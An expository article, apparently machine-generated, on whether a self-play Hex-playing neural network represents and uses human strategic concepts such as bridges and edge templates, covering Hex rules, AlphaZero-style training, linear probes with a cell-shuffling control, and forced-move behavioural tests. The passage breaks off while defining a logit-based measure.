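# Concepts That Can Be Decoded from a Hex-Playing Network but Are Not Reliably Used in Play

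## Hex, its templates and the agent that was tested

Hex is a board game for two players, each of whom tries to build an unbroken chain of stones between two opposite sides of a board of hexagonal cells. Some of the strongest Hex programs are given only the rules and learn by playing against themselves. Such a program contains a neural network, which computes up to a few thousand intermediate numbers, called activations, for every position. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether a position contains a pattern familiar to human players. The simplest of these patterns is the bridge, which is two stones of one colour that do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the owner can take the other and connect the stones. A probe can detect a bridge from the activations, but this does not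 establish whether the program will take the second cell when the opponent takes the first.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examined a program of this kind for nine such patterns. By the end of training, the program could use all seven of the patterns that call for particular moves, including the bridge, to win positions that required them. It fell short only on the other two, dead cells and captured cells, which mark cells not worth filling. In about a quarter of the tests it still wasted a move on one of these cells, and the probes also detected these two patterns less accurately.

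Playing strength alone would not have settled the matter, because a program can win nearly all its games and still have a specific weakness. Lovering and colleagues give the example of ELF OpenGo, a Go program of the same family, which was exceptionally strong but only partly mastered ladders, a pattern that human players learn early.

### The rules, and why the first player should win

The Hex board is a rhombus of $n \times n$ hexagonal cells, and each cell away from the sides has six neighbours. Black and White take turns placing one stone on any empty cell. Stones never move or leave the board. Black tries to connect the top and bottom sides with a chain of touching black stones, and White tries to connect the left and right sides with white ones. The first player to complete such a chain wins.

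Hex cannot end in a draw. On a full board, consider the group made up of the top side and every black stone connected to it. If this group reaches the bottom side, Black has won. If it does not, the white stones along its edge form a chain from left to right, and White has won. A player can therefore stop the opponent for good only by connecting their own two sides, so attack and defence in Hex are equivalent.

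The first player, Black, wins with perfect play. The proof, usually credited to John Nash, is a strategy-stealing argument. Hex is finite and has no draws, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it is White. Black could then place a first stone anywhere and afterwards follow White's strategy as if that stone were not there. An extra stone never harms its owner in Hex, and if the strategy requires a move in the cell that stone already occupies, Black can play another arbitrary stone instead. Both players would then have a winning strategy, which is impossible, so the player with the winning strategy must be Black.

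The proof does not identify the winning moves, but computers have found them for small boards. *Stronger Virtual Connections in Hex* (Pawlewicz, Hayward and colleagues, 2015) reports that automated solvers had worked out who wins after every possible opening move on all boards up to 9×9, the size Lovering and colleagues used in their tests. People normally reduce Black's advantage with the swap rule (also called the pie rule), under which the second player looks at the first stone and then chooses which colour to play.

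### A bridge, move by move

In the strategy guide *Hex*, Seymour introduces the bridge through a game on a 9×9 board. Letters label the columns from left to right, and numbers label the rows from top to bottom. Black opens at e3 and White answers at c6. Black then extends to e4, next to the first stone. White plays e5, which does not touch c6. The empty cells d5 and d6 lie between the two white stones, and each cell touches both stones.

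If Black plays either d5 or d6, White plays the other and connects c6 to e5. Seymour calls this a double threat, and it lets White treat the two stones as connected without using a move to join them. This placement is also quicker, since White covered two columns with one stone, while Black's adjacent move gained only one row.

Seymour calls a pattern like this a template, meaning a group of stones plus the empty cells that keep them connected. An opponent's move into one of those cells is an intrusion. A template has no spare cells, so its owner must answer every intrusion to keep the stones connected. The guarantee of connection therefore holds for one template at a time. Seymour shows a position in which Black seems to have won with bridges all the way across the board, but two of the bridges share the empty cell j10. White plays there, intruding on both, and Black can save only one. A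 bridge's value depends on what surrounds it, so a program that could only recognise the diamond shape would not play well.

The general notion behind the bridge is the virtual connection, a link between two stones, or between a stone and a side, that its owner can complete even if the opponent moves first. Pawlewicz and colleagues write it as a triple $(x, C, y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two ends and the carrier $C$ is the set of empty cells the owner needs to carry the plan out. A weaker relative, the semi-connection, works only if the owner moves first. Two rules build large connections from small ones:

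- The AND-rule chains links in series. If $x$ connects to $u$ and $u$ connects to $y$, and neither plan needs cells that the other uses, then $x$ connects to $y$ when $u$ is already the owner's stone. When $u$ is an empty cell, the result is a semi-connection, because the owner must first spend a move on $u$.
- The OR-rule puts links in parallel. If several semi-connections join $x$ to $y$ and no single empty cell belongs to all their carriers, then together they make a virtual connection, since no one intrusion can spoil them all.

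The bridge follows in two steps. There is a semi-connection from c6 to e5 through the empty cell d5, with carrier $\{d5\}$, and another through d6, with carrier $\{d6\}$. The carriers share no cells, so the OR-rule gives a virtual connection with carrier $\{d5, d6\}$. Applying the two rules repeatedly produces much larger structures. A virtual connection between a player's two sides wins the game, even on the opponent's turn, so good players often resign long before any chain is complete.

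### What the seven positive templates give their owner

Lovering and colleagues took their nine patterns from guides for human players. Seven are positive concepts, patterns that show which moves to make. The other two, dead and captured cells, are negative concepts, which show cells that are not worth playing in.

Four of the positive templates can lie anywhere in the interior of the board. The *bridge* is the two-stone case. The *crescent*, the *trapezoid* and the *span* each have four stones, in Seymour's classification, and give their owner more than one way to keep the stones together. In the span, one empty cell matters most. If the opponent intrudes anywhere else, the owner takes that cell and the two halves join directly; if the opponent takes it, the owner has a reply that makes two bridges at once. One of the replies to an intrusion into the crescent likewise ends in a bridge, between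 a chain of three stones and a single one. (Seymour leaves the trapezoid as an exercise.)

The *edge* template secures a stone's connection to one of its owner's sides. In the smallest version, the stone stands on the second row with two empty cells between it and the side. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the owner takes the other, as with a bridge. A stone on the third row can be equally secure if it has more room. Its owner can either step straight down to the second row or bridge down to it, and both moves produce the smaller template. None of the opponent's eight possible intrusions blocks both plans. The study counts two edge templates as a single concept.

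The last two templates concern ladders. Suppose Black's stones have reached the second row from one of Black's own sides but cannot connect to that side. Black moves along the row, threatening to connect with each next move, and White has to block every time. This produces two parallel lines of stones along the side. Black gains nothing by simply continuing, because White's blocking stones are forming a chain across the board.

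A *ladder escape* is an attacker's stone that already stands in the path of the ladder. When the ladder reaches it, the attacker has two ways to get to the side of the board, and the defender can block only one. The stone has to be there before the ladder starts, because if the attacker spends a move adding it later, the defender uses the next move to stop the ladder. The *bottleneck* is a formation from which many ladders start. It favours the defender, who can hold the attacker off by answering each push. It counts as positive even though it is defensive because, like the others, it has definite right answers, and the player who owns it comes out ahead by playing them.

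### How an AlphaZero-style agent learns

AlphaZero is a learning method from the company DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used it to beat the leading chess and shogi programs of the time, starting from random play. Older chess programs score a position with features that people wrote by hand, such as material and king safety. AlphaZero has one neural network in their place,

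$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

Here $s$ is the board position and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The network has two outputs, a policy head and a value head. The policy head gives a vector $\mathbf{p}$ with a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$. The value head gives a number $v$ that estimates the game's outcome for the player to move, from $-1$ for a loss to $+1$ for a win.

The agent runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) before each move, rather than simply playing the move with the highest $p_a$. The search looks ahead by playing out lines from the current position. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) describes the four values that the search stores for every move $a$ in every position $s$ it has reached: a visit count $N(s,a)$, a total value $W(s,a)$, the mean value $Q(s,a)$ and the prior probability $P(s,a)$ from the policy head.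 Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where $U$ is a bonus for moves that have a high prior probability and that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the mean value of every move that led there. After a fixed number of simulations, the search returns its own distribution over moves, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, in proportion to how often it visited each one.

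The search can improve on the policy that guides it, as a bridge shows. Suppose White's whole connection depends on the bridge between c6 and e5, Black has just intruded at d5, and the policy head, early in training, gives the saving reply d6 a probability of only 0.2. If the search tries d6 even once, it reaches a finished game with a value of $+1$, which comes from the rules rather than from a network estimate. The average $Q$ for d6 is then as high as it can be, so later simulations also choose d6, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ ends up with most of its weight on that move.

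Training then pulls the network towards the search. The agent plays both sides of a game, drawing each move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the rules score the final position as $z$. In Hex $z$ is $+1$ for the winner and $-1$ for the loser. For each position the method adjusts $\theta$ so as to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result $z$ and the predicted result $v$. The second is the cross-entropy between the two move distributions, where $\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}$ is the sum of $\pi_a \log p_a$ over all moves $a$. With the minus sign, this term is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. In the last term, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly training penalizes large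 weights.

Suppose the bridge example has only two legal moves, with made-up numbers for each. The policy head gives d6 a probability of 0.2 and the other move 0.8, while the search gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The cross-entropy is then about 1.47, and it would fall to about 0.33 if the policy head matched the search. Training therefore raises the policy head's probability for d6, so the next search starts from a better guess and later games supply better targets.

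No term in $l$ depends on how long a game lasts. A win in five moves and a win in fifteen both give $z = 1$, so training does not reward the agent for finishing quickly once its win is certain.

### The agent from Jones

Lovering and colleagues used an agent that Jones (2021) had already trained for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. To measure how playing strength grows with computing power, Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and published them. The models are tiny compared with the original AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate games for the original, while Jones could train an agent to perfect play on the 9×9 board in a little under three hours on one ordinary graphics card.

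Jones made several changes to the standard recipe, some of which affect what a test of concepts can find. The search builds a tree of only 64 nodes, in both training and evaluation. An empty 9×9 board offers 81 moves, so at the start of a game the search cannot try every move, and the policy head has to narrow the choice. However, Jones set the coefficient of the exploration bonus to about 1/16, where earlier work had used 2, which makes the search depend less on the policy head's prior and more on its own results. Jones also replaced plain visit counts with a small optimisation at each node, so that a strong move shows up in $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ after fewer simulations. Jones left out the swap rule to keep the game simple, and instead evened out the first player's advantage by having each agent play Black in half of the 1,024 matches between any two agents and White in the other half.

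The network also differs from those of AlphaZero and its open copies, which are convolutional. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over every part of the board, so it processes neighbouring cells together, and a pattern learned in one corner carries over to the others. Jones used fully connected layers with residual links (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output). The network receives the board as one long list of numbers, and every number feeds every neuron of the first layer. Nothing in this design marks d5 as a neighbour of d6 but not of h2, or links a bridge in one place to the same bridge one row down. A 9×9 board has 176 places where a bridge can lie, 64 in one direction and 56 in each of the other two, and the network must have learned from play whatever it computes about them in common. Finding a bridge in its activations is therefore more interesting than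 it would be in a network with the geometry built in.

Lovering and colleagues report their main results for one agent, which goes by the run name "grubby", and repeat them on three others.

| Agent | Layers | Neurons per layer | Search nodes | Training checkpoints | Wins as Black against MoHex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grubby (main) | 8 | 512 | 64 | 20 | 92.2% |
| recent | 8 | 256 | 64 | 19 | 77% |
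| baggy | 4 | 512 | 64 | 20 | 92.2% |
| vital | 2 | 1024 | 64 | 20 | 92.2% |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network from some point in training, and the series of them makes it possible to follow how a concept develops. (The main text of the study counts 21 for the main agent and its supplement 20. Jones's schedule allowed for 21 in a run that used its full computing budget.)

MoHex, the opponent in the last column, is an older type of Hex program that is partly handwritten. *MoHex 2.0* (Huang, Arneson and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a tree search with two extra engines, one that computes virtual connections and one that finds cells the program can safely ignore. Unlike Jones's agents, MoHex also has an explicit rule for bridges. When a move in one of its simulated games attacks a bridge, the program always replies by saving it. Without this rule, an earlier version of MoHex was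 about 100 Elo points weaker.

Jones treats MoHex as a perfect player on boards up to 9×9. Without the swap rule, Black always has a winning strategy from the empty board, so in every game the agent lost as Black, it made at least one real mistake that MoHex then exploited. The agent's 92.2% win rate therefore means that it is close to perfect and makes such a mistake in roughly one game in thirteen. The win rate does not show what kind of mistake it was. It also does not separate the agents very well, because three of the four have exactly the same figure, though one has two layers and another eight.

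### Three claims about one bridge

The claim that a network "has the concept" of a bridge may mean any of three things. The white stones on c6 and e5 again serve as the example.

The weakest claim is that the bridge is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict from the activations whether a bridge is present on boards outside its training data. Researchers add the probe afterwards, and the agent's own policy and value heads may not use the activations it relies on. Lovering and colleagues give this as their reason for going beyond probes. Other ways of inspecting a network's internals have the same limit. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents attention maps, which show the cells a network weights most heavily at some stage of its computation, for a later network that plays Hex on a 19×19 board. One map highlights only the black stones that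 Black needs for a winning connection, and another seems to trace virtual connections. These maps are suggestive, and rather impressive on a board of 361 cells, but they do not show whether the network would choose another move if the highlighted pattern were missing from its computation.

A second claim is that the agent *acts on* the bridge. Black intrudes at d5, and White, who needs the connection to avoid losing, replies at d6. The evidence for this claim is the move rather than a probe's output. But the agent combines a network with a search, and the search may find d6 by trying it, as in the example above, even if the network doesn't represent the bridge at all. Lovering and colleagues recorded the policy head's own choice of move as well as the choice after search, which helps separate the network's contribution from the search's. Even when the policy head finds d6 without search,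 it might be responding to something less specific than a bridge, such as an opponent who is one move from winning.

The strongest claim is that the network's representation of the bridge is *causally used*, meaning that changing the representation changes the move in the expected way. To test this, one would leave the stones where they are, alter the activations so that they no longer represent the bridge, and check whether d6 is still the preferred reply. This claim can be false even if the other two are true. The activations might carry the information in a form that later layers don't use, while the network produces the reply at d6 by some other route. Lovering and colleagues found that probe results and play generally improved over the same training run. They acknowledge that they ran no counterfactual study, and so did not show that when the network fails to represent a concept on a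 given board, the agent also fails to use it there.

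## Labelling boards by template and reading the labels with linear probes

To find out whether a bridge is decodable, researchers need many boards that certainly contain one and many that certainly do not. In chess, some researchers have taken labels from the Stockfish engine's handwritten evaluation. Hex allows a simpler method, in which a program puts a template on the board and records that it did.

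### From a template to 2,500 boards

Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each concept. To make a board with a bridge, their program starts with an empty 9×9 board and places the template somewhere it fits, for example with white stones on c6 and e5. It then adds black stones at random. To make a board without a bridge, it uses the same number of stones of each colour but scatters the template's stones, so the two white stones might land on b2 and h7. Because the counts match, a probe cannot succeed by counting stones.

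These boards give the long-term version of the concept, in which the bridge helps White but playing it does not yet win. For the short-term version, the program adds stones that connect the template to its owner's sides. For example, White might get stones on a6 and b6, which connect c6 to the left side, and a row from f5 to i5, which connects e5 to the right. The bridge is then the only gap in White's chain, and White wins at once by playing d5 or d6.

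The program also varied the owner's colour, whose turn it was, and whether an enemy stone already stood inside the template. Lovering and colleagues report that none of these variations significantly affected the results and that only the connection to the sides did. For each concept, they trained the probes on about 2,000 boards and tested them on about 500, repeating the procedure with three random seeds.

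### A separate probe for each layer

When the network processes a board, each layer $\ell$ produces a list of activations $h^{(\ell)}$, which has 512 numbers in the main agent. Layer 0 is the raw board, before the network has done anything to it. A linear probe gives every number in the list a weight, adds up the results and answers "bridge" if the total is high enough:

$$w \cdot h^{(\ell)} + b > 0 .$$

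Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the probe's answers match the labels. Lovering and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer. They never combined layers, and they did not give the probes the outputs of the policy or value heads.

The restriction to weighted sums matters because the raw board already contains all the information. A few lines of code can find every bridge on it, and a large enough neural network could learn to do the same. *Excess Separability*, a 2026 paper about detecting whether a language model has trained on its test questions, notes, drawing on earlier work, that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input, so its accuracy means nothing without a baseline. A linear probe can pick out a bridge only if the network has put it into a form that a weighted sum can detect.

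The raw board is not in that form. The pairs c6–e5 and f8–h7 are bridges, but c6–h7 and e5–f8, which use the same four cells, are not. If each pair is placed on its own board and everything else stays the same, the two boards with a bridge together use the weights of c6, e5, f8 and h7 once each, and so do the two boards without one. A linear probe on the raw board therefore gives both sets the same total score, so it cannot put both bridges above the threshold and both other pairs below it. If a probe at a later layer classifies all four boards correctly, the network has computed something about pairs of cells.

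### A control that shuffles the cells

High accuracy could still come from features of the boards that have nothing to do with Hex. Lovering and colleagues therefore drew up a control. They map every cell to another by one random permutation and apply it to all the boards of a concept. Whatever stood on c6 might go to h2 and whatever stood on e5 to b8, on every board alike. The labels stay as they were. The shuffled boards contain the same information as the originals, but their patterns have no meaning in Hex. The researchers run them through the same trained network and train a second set of probes on the result. If $a_\ell$ is the accuracy at layer $\ell$ on real boards and $c_\ell$ the accuracy on shuffled ones, the selectivity is

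$$s_\ell = a_\ell - c_\ell .$$

The measure comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which used a control that changed the labels but not the inputs. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, for parts of speech. Their control task randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because this second probe could learn random tags almost as well as real ones, its accuracy on the real tags was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

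*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this design because the random task hardly resembles language, since a word such as "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and because a pure memoriser is the best possible solution to it. The design has a more basic problem in Hex because whole boards, unlike words, hardly ever recur. A probe that memorised random labels for 2,000 training boards would therefore be right about half the time on new ones.

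Outperforming probes trained on randomly reassigned labels is a weak test. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) probed a small language model for properties of game boards, scoring the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe for how far a game had progressed scored 0.996, while the best score in 999 random reshufflings of the labels was 0.58. This comparison rules out a probe that has merely fitted noise, but a probe could pass it by using any regularity that goes with the true labels, including one that has nothing to do with the concept. The Hex control is more demanding because it keeps the true labels but destroys the geometry.

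### Why selectivity is zero at the input

On the raw board, the control is no harder than the real task. Write the board as a list of numbers $x$ and the shuffling as a permutation matrix $P$, so that the shuffled board is $Px$. A permutation only reorders the entries of a list, and therefore $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix. If $w$ is any set of probe weights, then

$$(Pw)\cdot(Px) = w^{\top}P^{\top}P\,x = w\cdot x .$$

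If the shuffle moves the contents of c6 to h2, moving the probe's weight for c6 to h2 as well leaves every score unchanged. Each probe for real boards therefore has a corresponding probe for shuffled boards that gives the same answer on the shuffled version of every board, in both the training set and the test set.

This shows only that an equally good probe exists. Training also has to find it, and Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, give the argument that it does. For a linear model with squared error, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights to

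$$w - \eta X\left(X^{\top}w - y\right),$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training boards and $y$ holds their labels. Replace $X$ by $PX$ and $w$ by $Pw$. The two permutations inside the bracket cancel, and the result is the old result multiplied by $P$. If the two probes start as twins, they remain twins after every step. In practice each starts from its own random weights, so their accuracies differ a little by chance. Li and colleagues extend the result to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, as long as the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution.

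Selectivity at layer 0 is therefore zero up to noise for every concept. A clearly positive value there would indicate a mistake in the code.

The same reasoning applies to the whole network before training. Because Jones used fully connected layers, shuffling the cells has the same effect as reordering the columns of the first layer's weight matrix. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, the reordered matrix is as likely as the original, so the expected selectivity is zero at every layer. Any reliable selectivity in the trained agent must therefore come from training. This argument would not hold for a convolutional network.

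Other researchers test this by probing an untrained network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) cites a network trained on Othello, where probes recover the board from the trained network's activations but fail on a randomly initialised copy. For a fully connected Hex network, the shuffled boards provide much of the same assurance.

### What selectivity means deeper in the network

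The twin argument does not hold past the first layer. The trained network's weights stay in place when the cells are moved, so the network applies what it learned about c6 and its neighbours to whatever stones now lie there. The comparison is then between activations for recognisable boards and activations for boards that make no sense in Hex.

Because $a_0$ and $c_0$ are equal up to noise, the selectivity of any layer splits into two parts:

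$$a_\ell - c_\ell = (a_\ell - a_0) + (c_0 - c_\ell).$$

The first part is how much the network's processing raises probe accuracy on real boards compared with the raw input. The second is how much the processing lowers accuracy on shuffled boards. The following accuracies are invented for illustration.

| Where the probe reads | Real boards | Shuffled boards | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
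| Layer A | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Layer B | 76% | 51% | 25 points |

Layers A and B have the same selectivity. Layer A makes the bridge much easier to read, a gain of 30 points, and also helps a little on the shuffled boards. In layer B the gain is 16 points. The other 9 come from the shuffled boards, where the layer has lost nearly everything that a probe on the raw board could use. That loss should not count in the layer's favour, because training a network to choose moves does little to make it preserve the exact positions of stones in an arrangement that never comes up in play, and its later layers may well discard them.

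Selectivity by itself therefore shows only that the trained network processes the real arrangement differently from a shuffled one. To measure how much of this difference is a gain in readability, we also need the probe's accuracy on the raw board. Lovering and colleagues trained that probe, so the comparison requires no new experiment.

### Which concepts the probes could read

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues took the layer whose probe was most accurate on the test boards and reported the selectivity there. Their bar chart shows high selectivity for short-term concepts, somewhat lower selectivity for long-term ones, and lower still for dead and captured cells.

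Only the bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span appear as both short-term and long-term concepts. The edge and ladder templates appear only as short-term concepts, and dead and captured cells only as long-term ones. Comparisons between the short-term and long-term versions should therefore use only the four interior templates. The fair comparison for dead and captured cells is with the long-term versions of those templates, and they do worse on that comparison too.

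Ladder escapes and bottlenecks are an exception among the short-term concepts. The probes detected them easily but also succeeded on the shuffled boards, so their selectivity was low. Lovering and colleagues suggest that these templates are easy to detect because they lie along the edges of the board and have fewer possible configurations.

This could help the control as well, by the twin argument. The stones of a ladder template are always near a side, while in the negative examples they may be anywhere. A weighted sum can use this difference by giving high weights to the cells near that side, without considering pairs of stones. Shuffling moves those cells, but always to the same places, so a new probe can learn where they are. If the real probe scored 98% and the control 95% (again invented numbers), selectivity would be 3 points, and even a perfect real probe could raise it only to 5.

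*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, treats low selectivity as a sign that one cannot tell whether a probe used the intended structure or a spurious feature. That reading fits the ladder result, where low selectivity does not show that the network fails to represent ladders.

Better negative examples could show whether the probes detect the templates or something correlated with them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a similar problem. Its probes had to predict whether activations copied from one point in a language model's written reasoning would recover the answer. Activations from earlier points worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how far along the reasoning was. One control shuffled the true labels only among activations from the same point,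 so that an activation's point in the reasoning was the only information left for predicting its label. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

For a ladder escape, the equivalent would be to move the stone along its row from in front of the ladder to behind it. The stone would be just as near the side but would no longer help the attacker. A probe that still told the two boards apart would be responding to more than the stone's distance from the side.

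### Where in the network the concepts are easiest to read

The probes read long-term concepts best in the middle layers of the main agent and short-term concepts best in the final layers. Lovering and colleagues compare this with language models, in which syntactic information tends to peak in the middle layers and task-specific features tend to concentrate in the upper ones. They also cite concurrent work on chess that found short-term concepts in higher layers than long-term ones.

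The agent's design may explain this. The policy and value heads take their input from the end of the network. In a short-term position the template decides the game at once, so a network that estimates the result correctly must have some information about the template in its last layers. A long-term bridge among random black stones has little effect on who wins. The network may need to represent the bridge as an intermediate step towards evaluating the whole board, but later layers need not preserve that information.

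If that is right, a short-term probe may not be reading the template at all. It could succeed by reading that White is one move from winning, if the negative boards lack such a threat. One could check this by training a probe on short-term bridges and testing it, without further training, on short-term crescents. Success would suggest that the probe relies on something the two have in common, and an imminent win is the obvious candidate. (The crescent can also reduce to a bridge, so one would want to try other templates too.)

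Comparing layers by accuracy has another problem, which Hewitt and Liang found with ELMo. Their linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). They proposed that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, and that the probe used this as a shortcut to the part of speech. Lovering and colleagues ranked their layers by accuracy. Ranking them by selectivity might give a different order, particularly for ladders, where much of the accuracy remains after the shuffling.

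The researchers also counted the best layers for the three other agents. The shallowest of these, "vital", has three layers to probe, so its "middle" is a single layer and it can provide little evidence about a gradual progression through a network.

### What a template label leaves open

The labels are more exact than most labels in this kind of research because the program draws the templates itself, so nobody has to judge whether a position contains a bridge. The only obvious source of error is in the negative boards, where scattered stones might form the template by accident. Two stones can occupy 3,240 different pairs of cells on a 9×9 board, and 176 of these pairs have the shape of a bridge. Unless the program discards such cases, about 5% of the negative boards for the bridge will contain one. Accidents should be much rarer for templates of four stones.

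Even when a label is exact, a simpler property can predict it well. The stones of a template are close together, and scattered stones usually are not. On the 9×9 board, 208 of the 3,240 pairs of cells touch and another 351 are two steps apart, including all the bridges. A crude rule could label a board *bridge* whenever its two white stones are within two steps of each other. It would be right on every long-term board with a bridge and wrong on only 559 (17%) of the 3,240 scattered pairs. On equal numbers of both kinds of board, it would be right about 91% of the time, without testing whether White can connect the stones.

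The shuffling control does not rule out a probe that detects only how close stones are to each other. Shuffling separates neighbouring stones, so it removes closeness from the control boards along with the bridges, and such a probe would still have high selectivity. High selectivity therefore supports only the conclusion that the activations encode some geometric property that occurs with the template. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes high selectivity as an indication that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, which is too strong a conclusion for the Hex probes.

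*Excess Separability* proposes a remedy that would work well here. In addition to a task with random labels, it calls for the strongest classifier possible using only surface differences between the two sets of examples. For the bridge, the rule about two steps is a candidate, and a probe would then have to beat 91% rather than 50%. Doing so would not be enough to show that the probe detects a connection, but it would rule out the simplest alternative explanation.

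The boards also differ from those in the agent's games. Random stones rarely look like the result of two players trying to win, so a probe trained on them may work less well on real positions. This would be simple to test, since a program can find templates in recorded games as exactly as it can draw them. The probe would need a more specific question, such as whether there is a bridge at c6 and e5, because a long game contains so many bridges that "there is a bridge on this board" is nearly always true. The specific question is also closer to what the agent needs, since it can't work out that it should answer d5 with d6 just from knowing that a bridge exists somewhere.

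The most informative extra board would be an intruded bridge used as a negative example. White's stones stay on c6 and e5, and two of the random black stones move to d5 and d6. The board has the same number of stones, and the white ones are the same distance apart, but the bridge no longer connects them. If a probe trained on the original boards still classifies this one as a bridge, it must be responding to the placement of the white stones, regardless of whether the two cells the template needs are empty. If its output changes, the activations it relies on also reflect the contents of those cells.

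With a single black stone on d5, the correct answer depends on whose turn it is. White can still connect by playing d6, but Black can cut by playing there first. Only a probe for the connection, not one for the shape, should separate these two cases. Lovering and colleagues included boards with an enemy stone inside the template, but apparently as a variation on boards that have the concept. The intrusion made no significant difference to their results, which fits a probe for the shape at least as well as a probe for the connection.

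A researcher could also train a new probe with intruded bridges among the negatives. High accuracy would show that the distinction between intact and intruded bridges can be read linearly from the activations, even if the original probe could classify its training examples without it. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the network might represent the distinction in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

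## Testing use with positions that force the move

To test whether the agent uses a template, Lovering and colleagues built positions in which the agent wins if it plays the template's reply and loses if it plays anything else. They call these behavioural tests.

### Building a bridge test

Suppose Black owns the bridge. A test board then comes about in four steps:

1. The program places the template at a random spot, for example with black stones on e4 and d6. The two stones share the empty cells d5 and e5.
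2. It connects both players' stones to their sides. Black gets e1, e2 and e3 above the bridge and d7, d8 and d9 below it. White gets a5, b5 and c5 on the left and f5, g5, h5 and i5 on the right.
3. It adds filler stones elsewhere to make up a valid board. Black already has eight stones to White's seven, which is right for a position with White to move, so here the filler would be equal for both colours.
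4. White intrudes at d5, and the agent has to move for Black.

Both players now need e5. A black stone there touches e4 and d6 and completes a chain from top to bottom. If Black plays anywhere else, White takes e5 and completes the fifth row. The filler stones cannot change this, because e5 is the only gap in either chain. (If White had intruded at e5, Black would have had to answer at d5.) With ten filler stones of each colour, the board has 45 empty cells, so a player who moved at random would choose e5 about 2% of the time.

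The same test is also used for the other positive templates, but the right reply does not always end the game. In the ladder escape, it sets up a win one turn later. Dead and captured cells need a different kind of test because the agent has to avoid playing in certain cells.

### Why the agent must be about to lose

An agent that is winning anyway can ignore an intrusion into a bridge and still win, and training does not reward it for winning sooner. This makes it unreliable to use the simpler test of taking any position with a bridge, letting White intrude and checking whether Black replies. Lovering and colleagues show the lack of preference for quicker wins with two endgames. In one, which they composed by hand, Black can win at once or can play a move that forms another bridge and wins a turn later. They ran the search 100 times on this board, and in most runs it gave the slower move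 the higher probability.

The second endgame comes from a game the agent played against itself. Black has three bridges that together guarantee a connection from top to bottom. Six of the possible moves bring the end closer, but the agent sometimes played another move that achieved nothing. Most moves had estimated values above 0.98, where 1 is a certain win, which gave the search little basis for choosing between them. In 49 of 100 continuations from this position, the agent took more moves than it needed. A test that counted every unnecessary move as a failure would show that the agent delays winning, but not whether it can use a bridge.

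The researchers also measured the effect of forcing by rerunning the tests for the bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span and edge without connecting the defender, the player trying to break the template. In the example, this removes White's row of stones. A white stone on e5 then no longer wins the game, and Black may be able to lead the chain around it. Pass rates were lower on these boards, which Lovering and colleagues attribute to the agent taking longer routes to victory.

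The two endgames make that explanation plausible, but they also allow another. Removing White's row also removes the threat of an immediate loss, so an agent that had learned only to block nearly finished chains would do worse too. MoHex could help distinguish these explanations by checking whether the moves that failed the unforced test still win. If they do, the agent was taking a longer route, and if they don't, it missed the win.

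### How the pass rates changed over training

For each positive concept, Lovering and colleagues tested the agent at every saved checkpoint, using 100 boards for each of three random seeds. The seeds vary the boards, not the training.

Like the main agent, the three others learned to use the positive concepts to win. Pass rates began to improve about halfway through training, around when the agent's overall playing strength rose. With search, the agent found the correct move earlier in training than it did with the policy head alone.

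Progress runs from 5% to 100% over 20 checkpoints, so "halfway" appears to mean the tenth checkpoint. Jones saved the checkpoints at exponentially increasing amounts of computation. If each came after 1.5 times as much computation as the one before (a made-up figure), the tenth would come after less than 2% of the total. The agent may therefore have started to pass these tests quite early, with most of its training computation still to come.

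A third curve follows the correct move before it becomes the agent's choice. The search gives every legal move a logit, in effect the logarithm of its probability. For each board, take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these logits. The correct move, with logit $x$, counts if

$$\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} > 1 .$$

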